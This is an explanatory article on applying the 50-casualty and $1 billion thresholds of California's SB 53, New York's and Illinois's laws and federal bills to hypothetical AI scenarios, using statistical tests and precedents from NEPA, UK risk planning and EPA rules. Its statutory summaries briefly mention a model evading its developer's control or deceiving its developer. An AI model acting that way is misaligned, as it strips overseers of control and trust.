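# Applying casualty and dollar thresholds to hypothetical AI scenarios before deployment

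## What the laws ask before any harm has happened

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of frontier AI models, the largest general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train. All three laws define catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Numbers that a law uses to separate catastrophic harm from lesser harm are called statutory thresholds.

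No known AI incident has reached either threshold. According to a client note from the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading laboratories have recently disclosed involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The duties still apply, because the risk of such an event is enough to trigger them. A developer has to judge, before any harm occurs, whether its model could contribute to a disaster of that size.

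### The California definition

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties to assess risk fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

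The definition of catastrophic risk stands in section 22757.11(c). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, shows it as one long sentence with several conditions, all of which a risk must meet:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- It comes from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- That activity "will materially contribute" to the harm.
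- The harm is large enough, meaning that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or that damaged and lost property costs more than $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model does one of three listed things.

SB 53 defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In American negligence law, foreseeable harm is roughly what a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated, so a developer probably could not claim ignorance of a route to disaster that other laboratories had already described in public. "Material" is harder to interpret, and the statute uses it in two ways. A material risk is one large enough to matter, which excludes remote possibilities, while a material contribution concerns how large a part the model must play in causing the harm. The statute sets no threshold for either.

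The list of activities includes storage, so a developer has to consider what could happen if thieves copied a model from its servers. It also includes use, which covers models that a company runs internally and never sells.

Meeting either the casualty threshold or the dollar threshold is enough. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so an illustrative attack that killed six people and seriously injured 50 would pass the casualty threshold with 56. Summaries of the law often leave out the injuries. A California Legislature analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the same attack would fall far short under that description. What counts as a serious injury, as property or as one incident is a separate question.

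The size of the harm does not settle the matter, because the incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would, if a human had committed it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
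- evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions shape which disasters a developer has to imagine. For weapons, the natural case is a human attacker advised by a model. For cyberattacks, the model has to act more or less alone, so a criminal group that used a model as a hacking assistant and directed it at every step would seem to fall outside the definition, even if the losses passed $1 billion. If a model's faulty dosing advice killed 80 hospital patients, that would probably fall outside it too, because the conduct is not on the list, even though the number of deaths is high enough.

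Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, regardless of casualties. The third covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. The third adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

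### From the numbers to a test of a model

SB 53 sets developers a two-stage requirement that is less direct than working out a casualty figure for every new model.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer defines thresholds for identifying models with capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer starts to treat a catastrophic scenario as possible. For example, a company might set one at the point where a model can guide a person with modest scientific training through steps that normally need a specialist.

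The developer then assesses each model against those thresholds, applies safeguards where the results show they are needed, and reviews both the assessment and the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy the model or "use it extensively internally". The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill now before Congress, separates the stages more clearly, with one clause on identifying the thresholds and the next on assessing whether each model has reached them.

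Developers therefore use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion mainly in the first stage, perhaps long before the model in question exists. Somebody has to judge whether more than 50 people could die if a model had a certain ability and a person with bad intentions had access to it. Once the developer has set a threshold for that ability, its testers measure the ability and need not think about casualties. Any error in the original judgment carries into every assessment that relies on it, so if the developer sets the threshold too high, a dangerous model can pass an honest and competent test.

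The statute specifies the size of the harm but gives no probability and no method of estimation. It expresses likelihood only in words: capabilities that "could" pose a risk, a risk that is "foreseeable and material", an activity that "will" materially contribute. One developer might treat a chance of one in a thousand as material and another only a chance of one in ten (both figures are illustrative), and each could cite the same text. According to the California Legislature analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks.

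This is in some tension with the findings at the head of the act, where the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. Reporting is now mandatory, but whether it becomes standardized depends largely on bodies outside the statute. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but SB 53 does not name any. The findings also give a reason for the looseness. They describe the frontier of AI research as "rapidly evolving", and a method written into law in 2025 might have suited only that year's models.

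### Who decides, and when

A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment for models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

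State officials, outside researchers, journalists and competitors see summaries of these documents. The developer may redact even the summaries to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A reader may therefore learn that a model stayed below a capability threshold without learning how the developer connected that threshold with 50 casualties.

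ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. ARI is an advocacy group that was arguing against a federal copy of SB 53, so it had reason to stress the law's weaknesses, but the law's text largely supports the criticism. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but the law does not require the developer to submit to an audit. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

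SB 53 limits a developer's freedom over method by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. An estimate therefore doesn't violate the law just because it later proves wrong, though it might if no reasonable person would have published it. A developer that can produce its scenarios, assumptions and calculations will find it easier to show that its statement was reasonable.

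A different part of the act covers harm that has occurred. If a catastrophic risk materialises, the developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Investigators can then count the casualties and losses, which nobody can do for a hypothetical scenario.

### How the numbers changed

Legislators reached the present figures after trying others. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the damage threshold at $500 million. The 2025 bill that became SB 53 raised it to $1 billion. A California Assembly committee analysis of a draft of that bill puts the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis puts it at 50. New York's legislature also started at 100 people in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then adopted California's figure of 50 when it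 amended the law.

| Text | People dead or seriously injured | Property damage | What became of it, or who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "mass casualties", no number | at least $500 million | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53, draft of 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | Legislature lowered the number of people |
| California SB 53, final | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | State emergency office and the public receive summaries |
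| New York RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | Legislature amended it |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | New oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 |

For the numerical thresholds, one estimate can serve in all three states, though different people will examine it. The agreement between the states is partly deliberate, and companies that have to apply the threshold helped spread it. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law, and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws create a national standard before Congress acts.

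Lowering the threshold in SB 53 from 100 people killed or seriously injured to 50 brought many more events within the law's reach. A hypothetical toxic chemical release that killed or seriously injured 70 people would have fallen below the draft's threshold but is above the final one. The speed of the change suggests that 50 is a political compromise and not a natural dividing line between two kinds of disaster. An assessor who estimates 45 deaths and serious injuries has little reason to regard the scenario as much safer than one with 55.

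The figures may not change for some time. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The statute also does not adjust the $1 billion for inflation, so the dollar threshold will slowly fall in real terms.

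### The federal bills

Congress had enacted no equivalent by early December 2026. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's two numbers and most of its wording, but the differences would matter to anyone writing a scenario. The bill adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help build, which would cover at least some of the human-directed hacking that California's definition seems to miss. It replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is not publicly available. It excludes lost equity value from property losses, so a fall in share prices after an attack would not count towards the $1 billion. The bill mentions probability in a clause that weighs a model's anticipated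 benefits against its catastrophic risks, but it gives no figure.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a July summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could seek an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Officials would then have to defend a judgement about 50 casualties or $1 billion under time pressure, against a company with every incentive to dispute it. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, the government would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model, according to Baker Botts. It would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk above the same two thresholds, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control.

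The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. It had 11 co-sponsors by the middle of that month, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version. The July text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as risk transparency and audits, but the revision would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and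 that Trahan might proceed without him.

By 4 December, the revised FRONTIER Act had two rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

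A bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of a Congress, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, but President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry, and the accord he and AI executives signed in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. For now, the binding American versions of the threshold are in state laws.

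### Probability, distribution, median, mean and percentile

The statutes set no numerical threshold for likelihood, so anyone applying them must either choose one or work without one. A few terms from statistics make either approach easier to follow.

An analyst can estimate the probability of a car accident from past frequencies. There is no such record for AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties, so a probability in this field mostly reflects somebody's degree of belief, and careful people can disagree.

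A distribution lists every possible outcome and its probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the same attack is attempted 100 times. In 60 attempts it fails and harms nobody. In 30 it kills or seriously injures 10 people, in eight it does so to 40 people, and in two it does so to 3,000.

The median is the middle outcome when all 100 are ranked from smallest to largest. Here it is zero, because more than half of the attacks fail. The mean, or expected outcome, is the average: 6,620 total casualties divided by 100 cases, or about 66 each. The 95th percentile is the level that 95 of the 100 outcomes do not exceed, which is 40 casualties here, and the 99th percentile is 3,000. The exceedance probability is the chance that harm will be greater than a given amount. For 50 casualties it is 2%, because two of the 100 cases exceed that number.

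The median and the 95th percentile are below the statutory threshold of 50, but the mean is above it, only because of two cases in 100. Rare, very large outcomes often raise the mean this way, and a distribution for a biological attack might well include them.

The example also assumes that somebody attempts the attack. Suppose analysts estimate a one-in-ten chance of one attempt in a given year and no chance of more than one (again, illustrative figures). The exceedance probability for that year is then 0.2%, and the mean falls from 66 casualties to about seven, well under the threshold. California's definition does not specify whether a developer should calculate the risk per attempt or per year.

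## Choosing between worst case, plausible case and expected outcome

An estimate of casualties from an imagined attack is a range of numbers, some likelier than others, while the statutory threshold is a single number. An assessor therefore has to decide which feature of the range to compare with 50. There are four obvious candidates, and each gives a test that a scenario can meet or fail:

- The maximum, or worst case, is above 50.
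- A chosen high percentile, such as the 95th, is above 50. This is one way to fix a plausible case, meaning a severe but reasonably possible outcome.
- The exceedance probability for 50 casualties is above a set level, such as 1%.
- The mean, or expected outcome, is above 50.

The same tests work for property damage, with $1 billion in place of 50 people.

### One attack under four tests

Suppose that a model helps someone release a toxic chemical in a crowded building, and that analysts describe the possible casualties with a lognormal distribution, in which most outcomes are modest and a few are very large. The logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so outcomes differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. This shape suits casualties because they depend on factors that multiply one another, such as the amount of chemical released and the number of people who breathe it.

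Two numbers fix the curve. The median here is 15 casualties, and the log standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 1.5. About two-thirds of outcomes lie within one log standard deviation of the median. To find that range, divide and multiply 15 by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which gives roughly 3 to 67 casualties. The other figures follow from standard formulas:

- The mean is 15 × e^(1.5²/2), or about 46.
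- The 95th percentile is 15 × e^(1.645 × 1.5), or about 177.
- The threshold of 50 lies ln(50/15)/1.5, or 0.80, standard deviations above the centre of the bell curve. About 21% of the curve is beyond that point, so the chance of more than 50 casualties is about 21%.

These figures assume that the attack happens. If the chance of one attack in a given year is 2%, and there is no chance of a second, the exceedance probability falls to 2% of 21%, or about 0.42% a year, and the expected toll falls to about 0.9 casualties a year.

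| Test | If the attack happens | Over one year, with a 2% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum above 50 | Met: the curve has no upper limit | Met: the attack remains possible |
| 95th percentile above 50 | Met: about 177 | Failed: zero, since 98% of years have no attack |
| Exceedance probability above 1% | Met: about 21% | Failed: about 0.42% |
| Mean above 50 | Failed: about 46 | Failed: about 0.9 |

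The worst-case test is the easiest to meet. The number of people a building can hold limits the possible casualties, but that limit is above 50 for almost any attack on a crowded place. The result therefore depends much more on where the author sets the scenario than on what the model can do.

The percentile test and the exceedance test are equivalent. The 95th percentile is above 50 casualties if and only if more than 5% of outcomes are above 50. An assessor who picks the 95th percentile has therefore set the exceedance level at 5%, perhaps without noticing. The choice of percentile matters a lot in the yearly column, where the 99th percentile is 15 casualties but the 99.6th is about 53.

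The mean is just below the threshold. About three-quarters of it comes from the 21% of attacks with more than 50 casualties, so it depends on how bad the analysts think the rare disasters would be, which is what they know least about. If they raised the log standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.6, the mean would rise to 54 and the scenario would count as catastrophic, while the exceedance probability would rise only from 21% to 23%.

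### Why averaging over the chance of attack would empty the statute

If the expected toll includes the chance that no attack happens, very few scenarios could exceed 50 casualties. An attack with a 2% chance of happening in a given year would have to cause more than 2,500 casualties on average. At the same odds, an attack that was certain to kill 2,000 people if it happened would have an expected toll of 40 a year and fall below the threshold. If the chance were one in 1,000, the attack would have to cause more than 50,000 casualties. It is hard to believe that a legislature that wrote "more than 50 people" meant to cover only disasters that large.

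The expected toll also depends on the period chosen, and SB 53 does not specify one. Over 55 years, the expected toll of the same scenario passes 50, although the attack is unchanged. Averaging can also err in the other direction, because a model that contributed to one unrelated death every week would have an expected toll of 52 a year, even though no single incident killed more than one person.

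### What California's wording supports

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, "foreseeable and material" describes the risk, while the numbers describe the harm from one incident. The most natural reading is that the assessor takes the size of the event as fixed, at more than 50 casualties, and asks whether an event that large is likely enough to matter. This is an exceedance test that describes the required probability in words instead of the usual percentage.

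Two other features of the text support the same reading. The harm must arise from "a single incident", and an average over many possible incidents, most of which never happen, isn't the toll of any of them. The act also treats catastrophic risk as a matter of degree, since one kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A probability can increase in this way, but a worst-case toll usually can't, because it would already have been far above 50 before the deception.

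A developer must set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. A developer's critics might argue that "could" makes a bare possibility enough, so the worst-case test applies, but the word applies only to whether the capability poses such a risk. It does lower the bar for the first stage of screening, because a developer need only show that a capability might create a material risk, not that it does, before setting a threshold for it.

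Ordinary English doesn't support reading "will" much more narrowly, to mean that the developer's activity must be more or less certain to contribute to the harm. There can be a risk that it will rain tomorrow without rain being certain. The act also requires developers to report harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which makes sense only if some catastrophic risks never materialise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) comes close to the narrower reading when it describes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in" the harm, but that phrase comes from the committee's synopsis, not the act.

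The exceedance reading is the best available, but it leaves open how much probability is "material". American courts face a similar question in securities cases, where a company must disclose uncertain events if they are material. The courts weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude. If a court took that approach to SB 53, the required probability would fall as the possible harm grew. A 0.42% yearly chance of slightly more than 50 casualties might be immaterial, while the same chance of 5,000 might not be. One of the act's findings gives this approach some support by calling for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". An assessor can prepare for it by reporting the exceedance probability at several levels of harm. In the example, about 21% of attacks pass 50 casualties and about 1% pass 500.

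The assessor's choice of column in the table also matters. The definition concerns a risk that deployment will contribute to actual deaths, which depends on whether anyone attacks, so the yearly figure of 0.42% fits it more closely. The 21% figure is more useful for setting a capability threshold, where the question is how bad things could get once a model has an ability and an attacker has the model. It also leaves out the least reliable number, the chance of an attack. Analysts can study how a chemical spreads through a building, but their estimate of how many people would try to release one may be little more than a guess, and a developer could make almost any scenario look immaterial by guessing low. It is sensible to publish both figures and list the chance of attack separately so that readers can change it.

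An authoritative interpretation of "material" is most likely to come from a court, in a case brought by California's Attorney General against a developer. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make some regulations, but these concern which federal incident-reporting rules can stand in for California's. Assessors working under the New York or Illinois law should check its adjectives and verbs as well as its numbers, because the choice of test depends on those words.

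### The FRONTIER Act adds a balance

The federal FRONTIER Act, in its July 2026 text from the US House of Representatives, keeps California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" and also requires developers to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

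Expected outcomes belong in this second step. In the chemical attack example, which averages 0.9 casualties a year, suppose the same model would also save 20 lives a year by speeding up medical research (another illustrative figure). On a simple count, the benefits outweigh the risk. Those 20 lives might influence what the developer decides to do about the scenario, but they wouldn't affect whether it is a catastrophic risk under California's definition.

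The bill directs the assessor to consider probability and magnitude without specifying how to combine them, so an assessor could reasonably give a single disaster with 2,000 deaths more weight than 2,000 deaths in separate accidents. It also sets no common unit for lives, dollars and scientific progress, and no period over which to add them up. Two honest assessors could reach opposite answers about the same model only because one was more hopeful about its benefits.

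For that reason, it matters who does the weighing. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to AI companies, despite their strong incentive to release risky systems. The bill partly meets this objection. Developers above very high revenue and spending thresholds would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether their mitigation was acceptable. If the assessor found that a model fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. But the assessor can only recommend corrections, and the company still makes the first decision to release a model, so ARI's main objection still holds.

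The Secretary's emergency power uses a different test. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is defined as a present or impending catastrophic risk, with no weighing of benefits. The Secretary could therefore restrict a model that its developer considered a clear net gain for the public. If the Secretary had already published methods for judging such risks, the finding would have to include a technical assessment that applied them. Over time, that requirement might produce the standard method that the state laws lack.

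### The American rule that required worst cases

American regulators have tried a worst-case standard before, in environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the consequences of major projects before approving them. In 1977 President Carter told the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, to write binding regulations under the act. One of them required agencies to include a worst-case analysis, with some indication of how probable that case was, when they could not obtain or afford important information.

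CEQ dropped the requirement in 1986. Its reasons appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), and apply rather well to AI scenarios. Many commenters on the rule had complained that the inquiry had no limit, because an author could always make the worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, wrote to CEQ that the rule had no discernible link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty, and that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". CEQ added that lawsuits over the rule had forced agencies to spend time and money on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful.

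The case concerned a ski resort proposed for Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. Local opponents argued that the Forest Service had not properly assessed the resort's effect on a herd of mule deer. The federal appeals court held that if the Forest Service could not make a reasoned assessment, it had to analyse the worst case. The court said CEQ's repeal of the worst-case rule made no difference, because the rule had only written down what earlier court decisions already required.

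The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects even under great uncertainty, but neither those decisions nor NEPA itself required a worst-case analysis. The Court found that CEQ had good reason for the change, accepting its explanation that the old rule distorted decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms.

CEQ said that its 1986 rule kept agencies' duty to describe the consequences of a remote but potentially severe event. The rule now required them to summarise the credible science and evaluate the effects using methods that scientists generally accept. A developer who followed the same approach would still describe the scenario in which thousands die, but would have to support each step with evidence.

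NEPA is a limited precedent because it governs process, and an agency that has properly studied a harm may go ahead anyway. It also has no equivalent of the 50-person threshold, so nobody had to decide whether a worst case was above or below one. The complaint about limitless inquiry is even more serious when there is a threshold, because adding one variable to a scenario can move it across the threshold.

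### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government takes a middle course in its National Risk Register, the public version of a longer government assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and gives a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

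According to an official document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the government uses one standard for all risks because different departments are responsible for different risks. Without a common rule, some might submit a best case while others submitted the worst. Each scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, reliable data or historical precedent.

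Having fixed the scenario, officials estimate its likelihood separately. They ask about a two-year period for malicious risks, because threats from attackers can change quickly, and a five-year period for the rest. The answer goes into one of five bands:

| Band | Chance of the scenario within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | more than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | less than 0.2% |

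Impact is scored from one to five across seven kinds of harm, including harm to people and the economy. The register plots each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact, without multiplying the two into an expected outcome. For instance, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, assumed to cause symptoms in up to half the population, has a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

This resembles the best reading of California's definition, since under both an assessor fixes the severity of an event before estimating its likelihood. An earlier online edition, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, states that the percentage is the chance of the reasonable worst case itself happening at least once in the period. That is less likely than an attack of any severity. Over two years, the illustrative chemical attack has a chance of just under 4% (band 3), while one with more than 50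 casualties has a chance of about 0.84% (band 2). An assessor who used the first figure for the second event would overstate its likelihood almost fivefold.

The British method still depends heavily on the word "plausible". The guide gives no percentile at which a severe outcome becomes a highly unlikely extreme, and the lowest band has no lower limit. Officials handle this less with formulas than by asking panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities to challenge each assessment. SB 53 does not require an outside panel to approve a developer's idea of what is plausible.

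### The case for each standard

People who favour the worst case usually start from the fact that disasters can happen before anyone has a good estimate of the risk. A law journal comment, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, points out that the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef off Alaska on 24 March 1989, while the Supreme Court was preparing its opinion in the case. The tanker spilled more than ten million gallons of crude oil, which overwhelmed containment and clean-up efforts. Defenders of precaution would add that nobody has a reliable probability for an AI-assisted attack, that some harms are irreversible, and that the company making the estimate profits from the AI's release while strangers bear the loss. If the probability is a guess by an interested party, it may be safer to leave it out.

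If the test leaves out probability, it does little to distinguish one model from another, because nearly every capable model could feature in some story with more than 50 casualties, as could a chemistry textbook. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a related habit "probability neglect", where people faced with a frightening enough outcome think about how bad it would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. Precautions also have downsides, including the loss of the good that a delayed model would have done. Sunstein accepts a case for special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so his position is closer to that of moderate defenders of precaution than it may first appear.

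The expected outcome uses every part of the distribution and lets a developer compare two safeguards by the number of casualties each would prevent on average. It is probably the best of the four measures for choosing between safeguards. It is a poor test of whether a risk is catastrophic, because an unlikely massacre can average out to less than one casualty a year.

A plausible case is easier for people to use than a worst case or an expected outcome. Emergency planners can prepare hospitals for 177 casualties, whereas a 21% chance of more than 50 casualties gives them little to plan around. But whoever decides what is plausible largely decides the result, and a single scenario can hide worse outcomes. In the example, a planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would not know that one attack in 100 causes more than about 490 casualties.

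A test based on exceedance probability, the chance that harm passes the threshold, makes explicit how likely that harm must be to count, which the plausible case leaves to judgement. But someone still has to choose that probability level, and the result doesn't show how far the harm might exceed 50 casualties. A developer using this test should therefore publish its chosen level before running the numbers, and show a severe scenario alongside the resulting percentage. US rules for chemical plants similarly require companies to present both a worst case and a more likely alternative.

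## How US chemical-accident rules prescribe two scenarios

Since the late 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required American chemical plants to describe hypothetical accidents as part of its Risk Management Program under the Clean Air Act. The program covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances, such as chlorine, ammonia and propane. The EPA issued the rule in 1996 as part 68 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

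Each site must estimate how far beyond its boundary an accident could cause serious injury, which EPA calls an offsite consequence analysis. Most sites must analyze two scenarios, a worst-case release and a more likely alternative. EPA sets most of the worst-case assumptions, which limits the analysis in a way the old NEPA worst-case rule did not.

### The worst-case release

The current text, in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, requires these steps:

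1. Find the largest amount of the substance in any single vessel or pipe. The operator may take into account written procedures that keep a tank below its full capacity.
2. Assume that all of it escapes. A toxic gas gets out over 10 minutes, so the release rate is the total quantity divided by 10. A toxic liquid spills at once into a shallow pool and evaporates. A flammable substance forms a cloud that explodes.
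3. Assume weather that keeps the gas concentrated. The wind blows at 1.5 metres per second (3.4 miles per hour) and the air is in stability class F, meaning very still air that mixes little, as on a clear, calm night. The operator may use milder conditions only if local records show that the weather was never this bad in the previous three years.
4. Credit only passive safeguards, such as earth banks around a tank, which work without people, machinery or power. They must also be able to withstand the accident. Alarms and automatic valves don't count.
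5. Calculate how far the gas or blast travels before it weakens to the endpoint, the level below which EPA no longer expects serious injuries from short exposure.

Each toxic chemical has its own endpoint. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000), a guide for warehouses, explains that many of these come from an industrial hygiene guideline for the highest concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for up to an hour without serious health effects or symptoms that would keep them from protecting themselves. For explosions, the endpoint is a pressure of one pound per square inch above normal, which can partly demolish houses and shatter windows. Both endpoints are thresholds for serious injury, and deaths usually occur only much closer to the source.

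The operator doesn't have to explain why the tank failed. The warehouse guide says the predicted frequency of the worst case is "not an allowable consideration". Of the four tests for comparing a scenario with a threshold, this approach is closest to the worst-case test, except that the author has little freedom to make the scenario worse.

EPA's worst-case scenario is also less severe than the worst possible accident. A warehouse might hold 100 to 200 cylinders of sulfur dioxide, each containing 150 pounds, but its worst-case scenario is the release of one cylinder. EPA acknowledges that an accident could damage several containers at once. It recommends that operators consider this as an alternative scenario if it is credible, so an alternative scenario can involve more gas than the worst case.

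### The alternative release

For the second scenario, the operator chooses an accident that is more likely than the worst case and would reach an endpoint beyond the site boundary, unless no such accident exists. The rule suggests split hoses, failed welds, overfilled tanks and punctured containers. The operator must consider the site's accidents over the previous five years and any failures found in its safety reviews.

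The operator can now count active safeguards, which need power or a human response, if they would still work after the accident began. EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) describes a failed hose that releases bromine at about 330 pounds a minute. The drop in pressure triggers an automatic valve within 30 seconds, so only 165 pounds escape.

| Assumption | Worst-case release | Alternative release |
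|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Ignored | Higher than the worst case, with no figure set |
| Amount | Everything in the largest single vessel or pipe | Whatever the chosen accident would release |
| Duration, for a toxic gas | 10 minutes | Depends on the leak and the time needed to stop it |
| Wind and air | 1.5 metres per second, class F | Typical for the site; EPA's tables use 3 metres per second and class D, which mixes more |
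| Temperature | Highest in three years, or 25°C with EPA's method | Typical for the site, or 25°C with EPA's method |
| Height of a toxic release | Ground level | Depends on the accident |
| Safeguards | Passive only | Passive and active |
| Endpoint for flammables | Blast pressure | Blast pressure, heat or the limit at which gas can ignite |

The alternative release scenario depends much more on the operator's judgement. It must be more likely than the worst case, but the rule sets no minimum probability, so a company could choose a leak that only just crosses its fence and leave out a larger one that also qualifies. The company must record its assumptions and its reasons for selecting the scenario, so an inspector can at least challenge them.

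### How the worst case decides a plant's duties

EPA sorts industrial processes into three programme levels. A process qualifies for Program 1, the least demanding, if it meets three conditions. Its worst-case distance must be shorter than the distance to the nearest "public receptor", which includes homes, schools, offices and parks. It must not have had a release in the previous five years that killed or injured anyone offsite or required an environmental response there. Its operator must also have coordinated emergency procedures with local responders.

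A Program 1 operator reports the worst case and the accident history, and certifies that it needs no additional measures to prevent harm offsite. Only Programs 2 and 3 require an alternative scenario, along with a management system, a prevention programme and emergency plans. Program 3, the strictest, applies to processes in certain industries and to those covered by a federal worker-safety standard, unless they qualify for Program 1.

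The number of people within the worst-case distance doesn't affect the programme level. One occupied house rules out Program 1, just as a city of a million would. EPA therefore needs only a distance, which is much easier to calculate than a number of casualties. Someone applying the state AI laws might instead have to decide whether an accident would hurt 49 people or 51.

Even the distance is uncertain. EPA's guidance gives the example of a tank in open country that holds 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that hospitals and manufacturers use to sterilise equipment. If all of it escapes over 10 minutes, EPA's table puts the distance to the endpoint of 0.09 milligrams per litre at 3.6 miles. EPA ran the same assumptions through two other computer models, which gave 2.2 and 2.7 miles.

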